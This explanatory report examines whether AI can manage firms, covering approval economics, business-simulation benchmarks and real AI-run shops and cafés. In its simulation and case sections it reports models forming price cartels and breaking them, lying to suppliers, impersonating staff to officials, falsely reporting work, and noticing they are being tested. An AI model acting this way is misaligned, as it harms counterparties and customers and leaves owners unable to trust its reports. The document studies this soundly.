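| Share of proposals that are bad | Losses prevented | Profits turned away | Net value of the director, before salary |
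|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250,000 | $95,000 | +$155,000 |
| 2% | $100,000 | $98,000 | +$2,000 |
| 1% | $50,000 | $99,000 | −$49,000 |

A firm would then do better to send the director only the few proposals that might ruin the company, since the director could still be worth keeping for those.

There is little direct evidence on whether people still beat AI at business judgement. In an Anthropic experiment described by The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement about the next step at difficult points in real research projects 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, a sharp fall in human review did not raise the share of changes that developers later had to reverse. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects and the slow decline of code that nobody understands. AI reviewers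 had also taken over much of the checking, so the result suggests that a second AI can replace some human review, but it is little evidence of what would happen without any human review.

### How much human work is cheapest?

Keeping some people may be cheaper than replacing them all. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, start from the fact that each gain in an AI's accuracy costs more than the last. A firm should keep improving the AI until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save, and leave the remaining work to people.

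Suppose people do work worth $1 million a year, and building an AI that leaves them a share *r* of it costs $10,000/*r* a year. The firm's total cost is

$1,000,000 × *r* + $10,000/*r*

The total cost is lowest when the human share, *r*, is 10 per cent, with $100,000 spent on the AI and $100,000 on the remaining labour. Cutting the human share to 1 per cent would raise the total from $200,000 to $1.01 million. But if 100 firms split the cost of building the AI, each firm's total is lowest at a human share of 1 per cent, where it spends $20,000.

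Li and colleagues applied a more detailed model to 420 tasks that involve recognising images. They found that a single firm could profitably automate about 11 per cent of what it pays people for such tasks, mostly by automating them in part. When a whole economy used the same system, the share rose sharply, and people kept only a small part of each automated task. This second case is more relevant to an AI general manager, which would probably run on a model that thousands of firms rent.

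Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often last, but this doesn't show that humans will keep control, because their model covers who does the work and not who makes the final decisions. A clerk who reads the 1 per cent of invoices that an AI manager can't read still has work to do, but has no authority over the firm.

### Approval that becomes a formality

A person can also have the last word and never use it. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, published in 1997, explains why a sensible owner might let this happen. A boss and a subordinate face several possible projects, some of them disastrous, so a boss who knows nothing about them won't choose one at random. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who has learned enough picks the best project, worth *B*. Otherwise the boss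 approves whatever the subordinate recommends, which has a probability *α* of being the boss's best project too and is worth nothing if it isn't. The boss can expect

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*

The boss always has formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority whenever the boss hasn't learned enough to disagree, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*.

Suppose the boss is a board and the subordinate is an AI that knows what the projects are worth 95 per cent of the time. The best project is worth $100,000, and studying the proposals gives the board an even chance of being able to judge them for itself. If *α* is 0.80, the board expects $76,000 without studying and $88,000 with it, a gain of $12,000. If *α* is 0.98, the gain is only about $3,500. Because studying gains less when the AI serves the owners better, a board whose time costs $10,000 per decision should study the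 proposals when *α* is 0.80 and approve them unread when it is 0.98.

But the board doesn't know *α*. Reading proposals is one of the main ways to find out whether the AI's choices still suit the owners, and a board that has stopped reading them may not notice if *α* falls after a software update. It would keep approving every proposal, and the firm would have become AI-managed without anyone deciding that it should.

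Overwork has the same effect as trust. Aghion and Tirole point out that a boss with many subordinates knows less about each one's projects, and so gives up real authority to them. At the software company He and colleagues studied, the doubling of approvals without comment fits this, although a reviewer who leaves no comment may still have read the code carefully. Knowledge, by contrast, helps people keep real authority. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions of AI-assisted programming, people made most decisions about what to do and the AI made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work the AI did for each instruction, so keeping experts in charge need not mean interrupting the AI more often.

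In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put less effort into finding projects when their boss interferes a lot, because the boss may reject what they find. An AI that isn't discouraged by rejection would keep looking, so a human director could overrule it more freely than they could overrule a human deputy.

A firm can also reserve human attention for a very small number of cases. Anthropic's automatic monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, Mint reports, and a second system flagged about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review. About 50 of those cases a week reached a human. People can study that few cases properly, but software chooses which ones they see, and the worst may never reach them if the software shares the agents' blind spots.

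A random sample of ordinary decisions would guard against that. If a fault affects 1 per cent of decisions, reading 300 a month gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours. The review can happen afterwards, so it delays nothing, but it comes too late for decisions the firm cannot reverse.

Some firms will keep a human approver because the law requires one, and others will drop theirs because faster rivals have done so. Owners can measure what an approver contributes by mixing a few deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones. Stopping eight out of ten would show that a director has real authority, whereas signing that many would mean the firm gets very little control for the salary and time it spends.

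## How well do AI managers run simulated companies?

Owners can test an AI manager more thoroughly than they can test a human approver, by having it run a simulated company. Software simulates the customers, suppliers and rivals, and the AI makes the decisions. Andon Market needed a lease and five months of trading to produce one set of figures, whereas a model can run a simulated company for 500 days for a few hundred dollars in AI fees. Researchers can then restart the same company under another manager, with the same cash and market. They usually fix the market's random events with a number called a seed, so that no manager wins just because it had better market conditions.

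### A software company with hidden customers

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts models in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. Each simulated week, the model has unlimited use of 34 tools, which let it set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity and negotiate with business customers. It can also search 19 tables of company records and write its own programs to analyse them. The score is the cash in the bank on day 500, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

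The market contains 26 groups of customers, some of which the manager can find only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough for the money, and they reconsider when the next bill is due. The manager can't see these preferences, only who joined, who cancelled and what people complain about on a simulated social network. If a thousand customers cancel in a week, the price may be too high, the servers may be overloaded, or a competitor may have raised expectations. A price cut would help in the first case, but in the second it would attract more users and overload the servers further.

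Many decisions also take weeks to show their effect. Suppose a company spends $100 on advertising to win a customer who pays $30 a month. The company recovers its money with the fourth payment, but loses $40 if poor service drives the customer away after the second. A manager who doubles the advertising budget will therefore see cash fall at first, whether or not the decision was good. Better quality brings only a partial advantage, because competitors respond by raising customers' expectations by 20 to 50 per cent of the improvement. They are slower to copy improvements aimed at a single customer group. Claude Fable 5 spent 88 per cent of its development money on these targeted improvements, compared with 11 per cent for Grok 4.20.

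Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. The table shows some of the results.

| Manager | Cash at the end of its best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
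| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt by day 59 | 3 |

Only three models finished with more than their starting $1 million. Nine others survived at least once but lost most of the money, and four went bankrupt every time. No model beat the baseline, a fixed rule that kept prices constant, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted server capacity to recent use.

The rule had an advantage because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulator and kept the best, whereas a model had to learn about the market while its money was running out. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that an AI manager's constant adjustments are worth a great deal. A human-controlled firm could follow such a rule too, and its director would have to approve it only once.

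Reporting only the best of three runs makes erratic managers look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two, so its average was about $3.8 million. An investor who backed thirty such companies might be happy with that average, but someone who owned only one would probably lose everything.

The score also rewards managers for running the company down. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both built up a large customer base, collected the cash and let the business shrink to nothing. Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run, and Sol had none by day 420. Of the three successful managers, only Claude Fable 5 still had a working company at the end.

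### Eight companies in one market

NovaMind's competitors followed a program, but in *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), AI manages the competitors too. Eight companies start with $500,000 each and sell to the same customers for 500 days. Every seven days, their managers set prices, stock levels, advertising, research and customer service. Each manager can see its own company's accounts and its rivals' public prices, but not their plans.

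Yan and colleagues first had eight different models run the eight companies. They then replaced one model at a time with a fixed rule, keeping the other seven models in the same companies and using the same seeds. This gave nine line-ups, each run with three seeds, for a total of 27 markets and 216 company results. Each of the nine managers, counting the fixed rule as one, had 24 results.

A company's score is its final cash, plus what its stock would sell for, minus what the company was worth at the start. The table's last two columns compare each model with the rule in the same seat. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

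| Manager | Mean score | Bankruptcies in 24 runs | Change in its own score | Change in its seven rivals' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +117 | 0 | +116 | +350 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98 | 0 | +132 | −221 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8 | 0 | +23 | +134 |
| Fixed rule | −47 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 1 | +14 | −98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0 | −53 | +109 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 3 | −55 | −518 |
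| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 3 | −327 | −131 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 9 | −460 | −180 |

(DeepSeek V4 Flash can trail the rule on mean score and still beat it in the same seat because the mean covers eight line-ups, while the same-seat comparison uses only two.)

Only 16 of the 216 companies went bankrupt, but 145 ended with a negative score. Survival is a weak test of management here, since a company can lose money for 500 days without going bankrupt.

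GPT-5.6 Sol gained $132,000 over the rule, but its rivals together lost $221,000, so the eight companies were $90,000 worse off in total. The way the simulator divides up customers helps to explain this. On each occasion when somebody might buy, the chance that they choose company *i* is

exp(*vᵢ*) / (exp(*v₀*) + exp(*v₁*) + … + exp(*v₈*))

where *v* measures how attractive each offer is and *v₀* is the attraction of buying nothing. If all nine values are zero, each company gets a ninth of the 690 daily opportunities, or about 77 sales. If one company raises its *v* to 1, through advertising or a lower price, its sales rise to 175. Of the 98 extra sales, 86 come from rivals and only 12 from people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The company has paid for its advertising, and the industry has sold very little more.

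GPT-6 Astra's rivals did better against it than against the rule. On average, their revenue fell, but they cut their spending by more. The markets in which all eight models competed still lost money overall, so GPT-6 Astra's presence reduced the total loss but didn't turn it into a profit. These totals leave out customers, who may have gained from a price war that hurt every seller.

A company's own gain matters more than the industry's total in determining which firms win, because a firm can grow by taking its rivals' customers. When Yan and colleagues repeated the runs for one seed, the overall ranking stayed much the same, although some models ranked next to each other swapped places in single repeats. Effects between particular pairs of companies were much less stable, and only 4 of 56 were larger than their typical variation from run to run.

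Beating a rule means little without knowing how good the rule is. GPT-5.6 Sol lost to the rule at NovaMind, which multiplied the starting cash almost sixteen times, but beat the rule here, which lost money. In the simulated coffee trade, five of eight models beat the baseline. GPT-6 Astra came out after Chen and colleagues' tests and might have beaten their rule too.

### Where people took the same test

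In an earlier experiment, in 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 344 students and South Asian bank executives in a simulation of the American car industry. GPT-4o beat the best of them on most measures, including market share and profit, but the simulation's board dismissed it sooner. GPT-4o had fitted the company so closely to current demand that it coped badly with shocks such as a pandemic. The model is long obsolete, so the experiment is very weak evidence of what AI managers can do now.

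Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, tested a similar ability to prepare for bad times. Their simulation, EnterpriseArena, puts a model in charge of the finances of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash. Over 132 months, the economy goes through booms and a recession. Each month the model can either close the books, ask investors or lenders for money, or wait. Closing the books is the only way to get an accurate picture of the company's position. Money takes one to six months to arrive, so asking only when cash is nearly gone is too late. Borrowing is easier than raising money from new shares, but the interest makes every later month harder to survive.

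The test covered eleven models, and only 16 per cent of runs lasted the full 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99 per cent of months and ran out of cash in every run. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did best, surviving 80 per cent of its runs, compared with 20 per cent for a version more than forty times its size. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

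Two finance professionals also ran the company, and it survived under both. They closed the books in 94 per cent of months and built up a large reserve before the recession. Their average score was $152 million, compared with $79 million for Qwen3.5-9B.

That gap is less impressive than it looks, because the score subtracts nothing for debts or for the shares that new investors received. It adds five times the last year's revenue to the cash in hand, with a small deduction for using the company's information tools. The two professionals finished with an average of $137 million in cash, about 90 per cent of their score, after raising $131 million by selling shares and borrowing another $76 million. They were much better than the models at raising money and keeping the company in business, but the score doesn't show that they earned a good return on what investors gave them.

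The two human players may also have known the simulator already. Han and colleagues had two experts check its accounts beforehand, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14. The players had the same amounts of experience, so they may well have been the same people.

### From one vending machine to a price cartel

Andon Labs, the start-up behind Andon Market, simulates a much smaller business in *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, pays $2 a day for the site and has a year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, restocks the machine and deals with complaints. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. No single step is difficult, but a year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a manager that forgets an order or stops negotiating will gradually lose money.

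Scores have risen quickly, from just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to an average of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra by late September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives scores for several recent models and the AI fees for some of them.

| Model | Average final balance | AI fees for the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
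| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Not given |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381 if a real owner had to pay the fees out of revenue. Newer models do not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

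These scores could be much higher. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. That figure is a calculation, not the result of a person playing the game.

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement there, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that had run short.

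In a later series of games described by Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the price. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to management and demanded a penalty for its rival. Management accepted complaints but never acted on them. Claude Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in all six of its games and broke 11 agreements with competitors.

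The two models had run into an old weakness of cartels, which is that each member earns more by secretly undercutting the rest. If three sellers share 90 customers a day at $2.15, each makes a profit of $19.50 on its 30 sales. A seller that charges $2.14 and wins all 90 customers makes $57.60. With no court to enforce the agreement, the others can punish the cheat only by cutting their own prices, and the cartel collapses.

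Models from the same company differ greatly in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its games and rejected it every time.

However, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or made the number up on purpose, which excludes memory errors.

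The evidence is mixed on whether AI managers earn more by lying. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that colluded less than its predecessors, stopped deceiving suppliers and also earned less. Other differences between the two versions could explain the drop in earnings.

### What the simulations leave out

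Misconduct is less risky in a simulation than in a real market. Suppose that lying to suppliers saves a company $2,000 a year, but a supplier who found out would cut it off, costing it $20,000. Lying is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. A simulated supplier doesn't call a competitor to check a quote, so it is less likely to discover the lie. Chen and colleagues also criticise *Vending-Bench* because a language model plays the supplier and can reward a manager for promises that no real business would believe. At NovaMind, by contrast, fixed formulas decide almost everything, and a bad reputation spreads from one customer group to another. However, NovaMind's customers cannot sue, and it has no employees who could go on strike.

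The simulations also leave out parts of the job that may be harder for AI. NovaMind's product is represented by a single number for quality, so the manager never has to invent anything. Chen and colleagues also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising. These omissions make AI managers look better than they are if AI is weak in those areas, and worse if it is strong.

Some of the restrictions hold the models back. At NovaMind, the researchers' software erased the model's working history every week, except for the model's own notes file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did even worse when using their developers' own coding tools, where they took far fewer steps per simulated day. A company might get better management from the same model by building better software around it, so the scores are not an upper limit on what these models can do.

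A manager that recognises the test may also behave unnaturally. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper behind *Vending-Bench*. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, it suspected a trick, and it placed such small orders that it missed wholesale discounts. This caution probably lowered its score, but another model might use what it remembered to score higher. Han and colleagues removed company names and dates from their data to try to stop models from recognising a historical recession and preparing for it.

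The same doubt applies to the evidence of misconduct. Inc. Russia reports that Andon Labs acknowledged the models knew they were in a simulation. Models might lie in a simulation but not in a real business, just as people bluff in board games without lying to their suppliers. Lukas Petersson replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, while nobody has shown that current models reliably can. Andon Labs has since started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models set up online businesses with real money. One early entry, a business that prints funeral programmes, had lost $503 after two sales.

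None of these experiments compares an AI manager with a human who uses the same AI. *CEO Arena* could be adapted to make this comparison. GPT-6 Astra would run one company alone, then run it again in the same market with a human director who had to approve its plan every week. If each review took ten minutes, the director would spend about 12 hours on a 500-day run and about 290 hours on 24 runs.

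Even then, a small difference would be hard to detect. If scores had a standard deviation of $100,000 between runs, a gap of less than about $57,000 after 24 runs of each kind could easily be luck. Using the same seeds for both would remove only some of that noise, because a model can behave differently each time it runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs at NovaMind used the same seed, yet one made millions and the other two went bankrupt.

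## What happened when AI ran real businesses?

Most of the real businesses that AI has run so far have lost money. Their records also show which decisions the AI got wrong and how often people had to help.

### A fridge in Anthropic's lunchroom

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the messaging app Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once. Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

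Claudius lost money, and Anthropic suspects that training it as a helpful assistant made it too eager to please. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to people who argued with it. It also offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. On a snack bought for $2.00 and priced at $2.50, that discount turns a 50-cent profit into a 12.5-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

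For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For about a day it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic could not explain what triggered this.

Other vending agents did little better that year. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

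The shop's results improved later in 2025, after Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius a web browser, a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, while the business added machines in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Since the models, tools and rules all changed during the same period, the results don't show how much each contributed.

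Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, called Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up the full price of an item. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents filled their channel with messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. A third agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, made a decent profit on many of its products.

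Claudius still needed a human's approval to pay for anything. People also stopped several bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to lock in a price for onions for January, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. Claudius also offered to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Anthropic does not report the cost of the AI or the human help, so the shop's reported profits may leave out much of its running costs.

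Claudius' customers were unusual as well, since many were AI company employees who enjoyed tricking it. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal journalists try, and they persuaded the bot to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. An ordinary office would probably have fewer people trying to trick the bot, but a larger business would attract people with more to gain from it.

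### A shop with too few customers

Andon Market is a more realistic test, because Luna serves the general public and manages human staff. Luna interviewed about 20 applicants by video call and rejected computer science students for lacking retail experience. But SFist (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely.

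Luna has less authority than its job suggests. Andon Labs signed the lease, and its staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Another automated system checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule.

The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, citing an investigation by Time magazine, reports that the shop had $61,186 left of its original $100,000 after five months. That balance probably makes the shop's finances look better than they are. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), or $37,500 over five months. The AI cost about $20,000, which sales roughly covered. Rent would therefore account for almost the entire fall in the balance, leaving about $1,300 to pay two full-time workers, the builders and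 every supplier. Andon Labs must be paying some of these bills from other funds.

The table roughly estimates the shop's monthly finances. It assumes that goods cost half their sale price and that the two workers cost $7,000 a month in total.

| Monthly item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,000 |
| Cost of goods (assumed) | −$2,000 |
| Rent | −$7,500 |
| AI fees | −$4,000 |
| Wages (assumed) | −$7,000 |
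| Loss | −$16,500 |

On these assumptions, the shop would need to sell $37,000 of goods a month to break even, more than nine times what it sells now. Even if the AI were free, the shop would need to sell $29,000. A human manager in San Francisco would probably cost more than $4,000 a month, so the shop would still lose money if a person replaced Luna, unless that person attracted several times as many customers.

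Luna is partly responsible for the low sales, since it chose what to stock. An employee said that many of the products come from Amazon, where customers could buy them directly, and etailment found a $25 history book selling for $48. Some of the current customers may also stop coming. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, acknowledges that some people visit out of curiosity about the AI.

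Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs. If the publicity brings Andon Labs clients, the shop could be worth keeping open even though it loses $16,500 a month, but an ordinary retailer couldn't justify its losses this way.

### The employee who was nearly always late

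In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had become the first known AI boss to fire a human, but the store's logs show that people did much of the deciding.

Luna wrote an employee handbook after Andon Labs asked whether the store had any basic rules. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. An employee late for 17 of 23 shifts would typically reach the third late arrival after about four shifts. But Luna lost track of the handbook and excused each late arrival, so none counted toward a warning. Once, the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem, and the employee clocked in at 11:08.

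An Andon Labs staff member eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning. Luna recommended dismissal only after the staff member said that several conversations about lateness had already taken place and asked whether the employee was "really the right fit". Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs admitted to Time that the question was leading.

In Fama and Jensen's terms, Luna did only part of the first step, the proposal. A human prompted it, approved it and carried it out. Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models and said that most would have made the same choice. However, agreeing with a strong hint from the owner is much easier than noticing the problem unprompted.

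Petersson thinks a human manager would have acted far sooner, and told Time that Luna's management style had contributed to the shop's losses. But the direct cost of the lateness was probably small. A shop with $4,000 in monthly sales takes in about $130 a day, so opening an hour late would lose it less than $20 in sales on an average day. Luna's patience may even have been sensible, given the cost of finding and training a replacement. The larger concern is that Luna had forgotten its own policy, so it was not choosing between patience and discipline.

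### A café that forgot its orders

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. An AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages it. Mona's instructions were to make a profit, be friendly and ask for new tools if it needed them, according to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). Mona arranged permits, found wholesalers and hired two baristas, who make the coffee.

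The café's sales began well, at 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in the first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Within a few weeks, less than $5,000 of the budget remained, though much of the rest had gone on one-off setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. At $10 a purchase, that would be less than $100 on most days, compared with about $330 a day at the start. Some early customers came for the novelty of seeing the AI, which wears off.

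*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from Andon Labs' own post, how an AI called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a cafe kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and 22.5 kilos of tinned tomatoes to replace fresh ones in sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

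Bread was a more serious problem because customers wanted it. On some days Mona ordered too much, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. She explains that Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of that window.

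Mona also lacked BankID, the digital identity that Swedes use to sign contracts and deal with the authorities. So it chose suppliers that didn't require BankID, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. People had to register the business and file its tax forms. While applying for an alcohol licence, Mona wrote to officials under the names of Andon Labs employees, apparently to be taken more seriously. It promised to stop, but soon did it again under another employee's name.

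### Which failures would matter elsewhere?

These failures have different causes, and some would be much easier to fix than others.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Giving discounts to people who argue; writing to officials in a colleague's name | Better models, strict procedures, a person with a veto |
| Memory | Losing the attendance policy; forgetting earlier orders | Stock records and rules that the model must check before acting |
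| Tools | Choosing an electricity supplier because it didn't require BankID | A human who can sign, or a legal form of digital identity for AI |
| Business idea | Paying $7,500 in rent for a shop that sells $4,000 of goods | A different business, or an owner willing to close this one |

Tools are the easiest to improve, and Project Vend suggests that improving them can help a lot. Better records could also solve much of the memory problem. A café's stock system can list every napkin the café has bought, even if the AI forgets ordering them. But records help only if the AI manager consults them at the right time. Luna already had the handbook in its files and didn't look for it until somebody asked.

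Newer models may not fix failures of judgement. In July, when Luna was running on the more recent Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late, then opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue", News Anyway reports.

A human owner using the same AI could easily have avoided many of these mistakes. The baristas knew immediately that a kitchen without a stove had no use for 120 eggs, so letting them cancel orders would have saved money without slowing the café down. In a business this small, a person can read every important order in a few minutes a day. These cases are therefore fairly good evidence for a human veto in small shops, but weaker evidence for one in a company that places 10,000 orders a day.

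Some of the same failures occur in businesses that don't sell physical goods. At HurumoAI, Evan Ratliff's software start-up, the agents gave him progress reports on work that nobody had done. In one, which Ratliff described in Wired in 2025, the agent acting as head of technology told him about user tests that had never taken place. The agents also had trouble supervising a human intern. AI is better suited to most of the work of a software company than to that of a shop, but its false reports may be harder to notice, because the owner has to inspect the product instead of counting stock.

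Skyfall AI plans to buy an existing online business, which would already have customers and several years of accounts. That would make changes after the AI took over easier to see than in these experiments. But Skyfall AI's target is to double the business's revenue, and the business could do that and still make no profit. For example, a business might sell $50,000 of goods a month, earn 40 cents on each dollar of sales before overheads, and make a profit of $10,000. If the AI doubled sales by spending another $30,000 a month on advertising, the business would earn $20,000 more before that expense, and its profit would fall to zero. A fair test would also need similar human-controlled businesses for comparison, since the whole market might grow or shrink in the meantime.

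### Software that directs workers in large firms

AI has a longer record of directing workers inside human-controlled companies. Amazon's trial of software that reassigned warehouse workers every three minutes shows how hard even one part of a manager's job can be. If walking to a new task takes one minute, leaving two minutes to work, the new task must be at least 1.5 times as valuable per minute as the old one to justify the move. Amazon's target for hours saved is not evidence that the system worked.

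In an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, Bing Bai and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned warehouse workers to receive their lists of products to collect from either a machine or a person. Both used the same rule, so the quality of the decisions didn't differ. Workers who got their lists from the machine thought the process was fairer and collected products about 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. Human-controlled firms can get this benefit too, because a human can set the rule and have a machine give out the lists.

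Platform companies let software direct far more people. Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger (2016) compared Uber drivers with taxi drivers in several American cities and found that, on average, Uber drivers spent about 30 per cent more of their working time with a passenger in the car. They suggested that Uber's matching technology was only one reason, along with its larger scale, flexible hours and prices, and inefficient taxi regulations.

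Workers also learn to manipulate the software that manages them. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson (2017) found that some Uber drivers agreed to log off together so that the system would detect a shortage and raise fares. An AI manager that doesn't shirk still has to deal with people who have their own interests and who can study its behavior if that behavior is predictable.

In all these companies, people chose what the software should achieve and could change its rules. The software made a huge number of similar decisions whose results were easy to measure, such as how long a passenger waited. Luna and Mona had to make many different kinds of decisions, some only once, and often got no clear sign of whether they had chosen well.

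### The search for a profitable example

There seem to be no reliable accounts showing that an AI-managed firm has made a profit after paying for its AI and human help. The vending business in *Project Vend* comes closest, but people approved its purchases and Anthropic didn't publish those costs.

Two struggling shops are still a very small sample. In the United States, about a fifth of new businesses close within a year and about half within five years, and nearly all of them are run by humans. If half of comparable human-run shops lost money in their first few months, two picked at random would both lose money a quarter of the time. Andon Labs' aims are also unusual. According to *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, the company evaluates and researches AI control in real deployments of autonomous organisations. Shops set up to discover what goes wrong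 may not show how well AI would run a business meant to make money.

Software and trading firms have little physical work and can spread the cost of an AI manager over far more sales than these shops can, which favours AI. A fee of $4,000 a month takes up all of Andon Market's revenue, but only 0.4 per cent of revenue at a software company with sales of $1 million a month.

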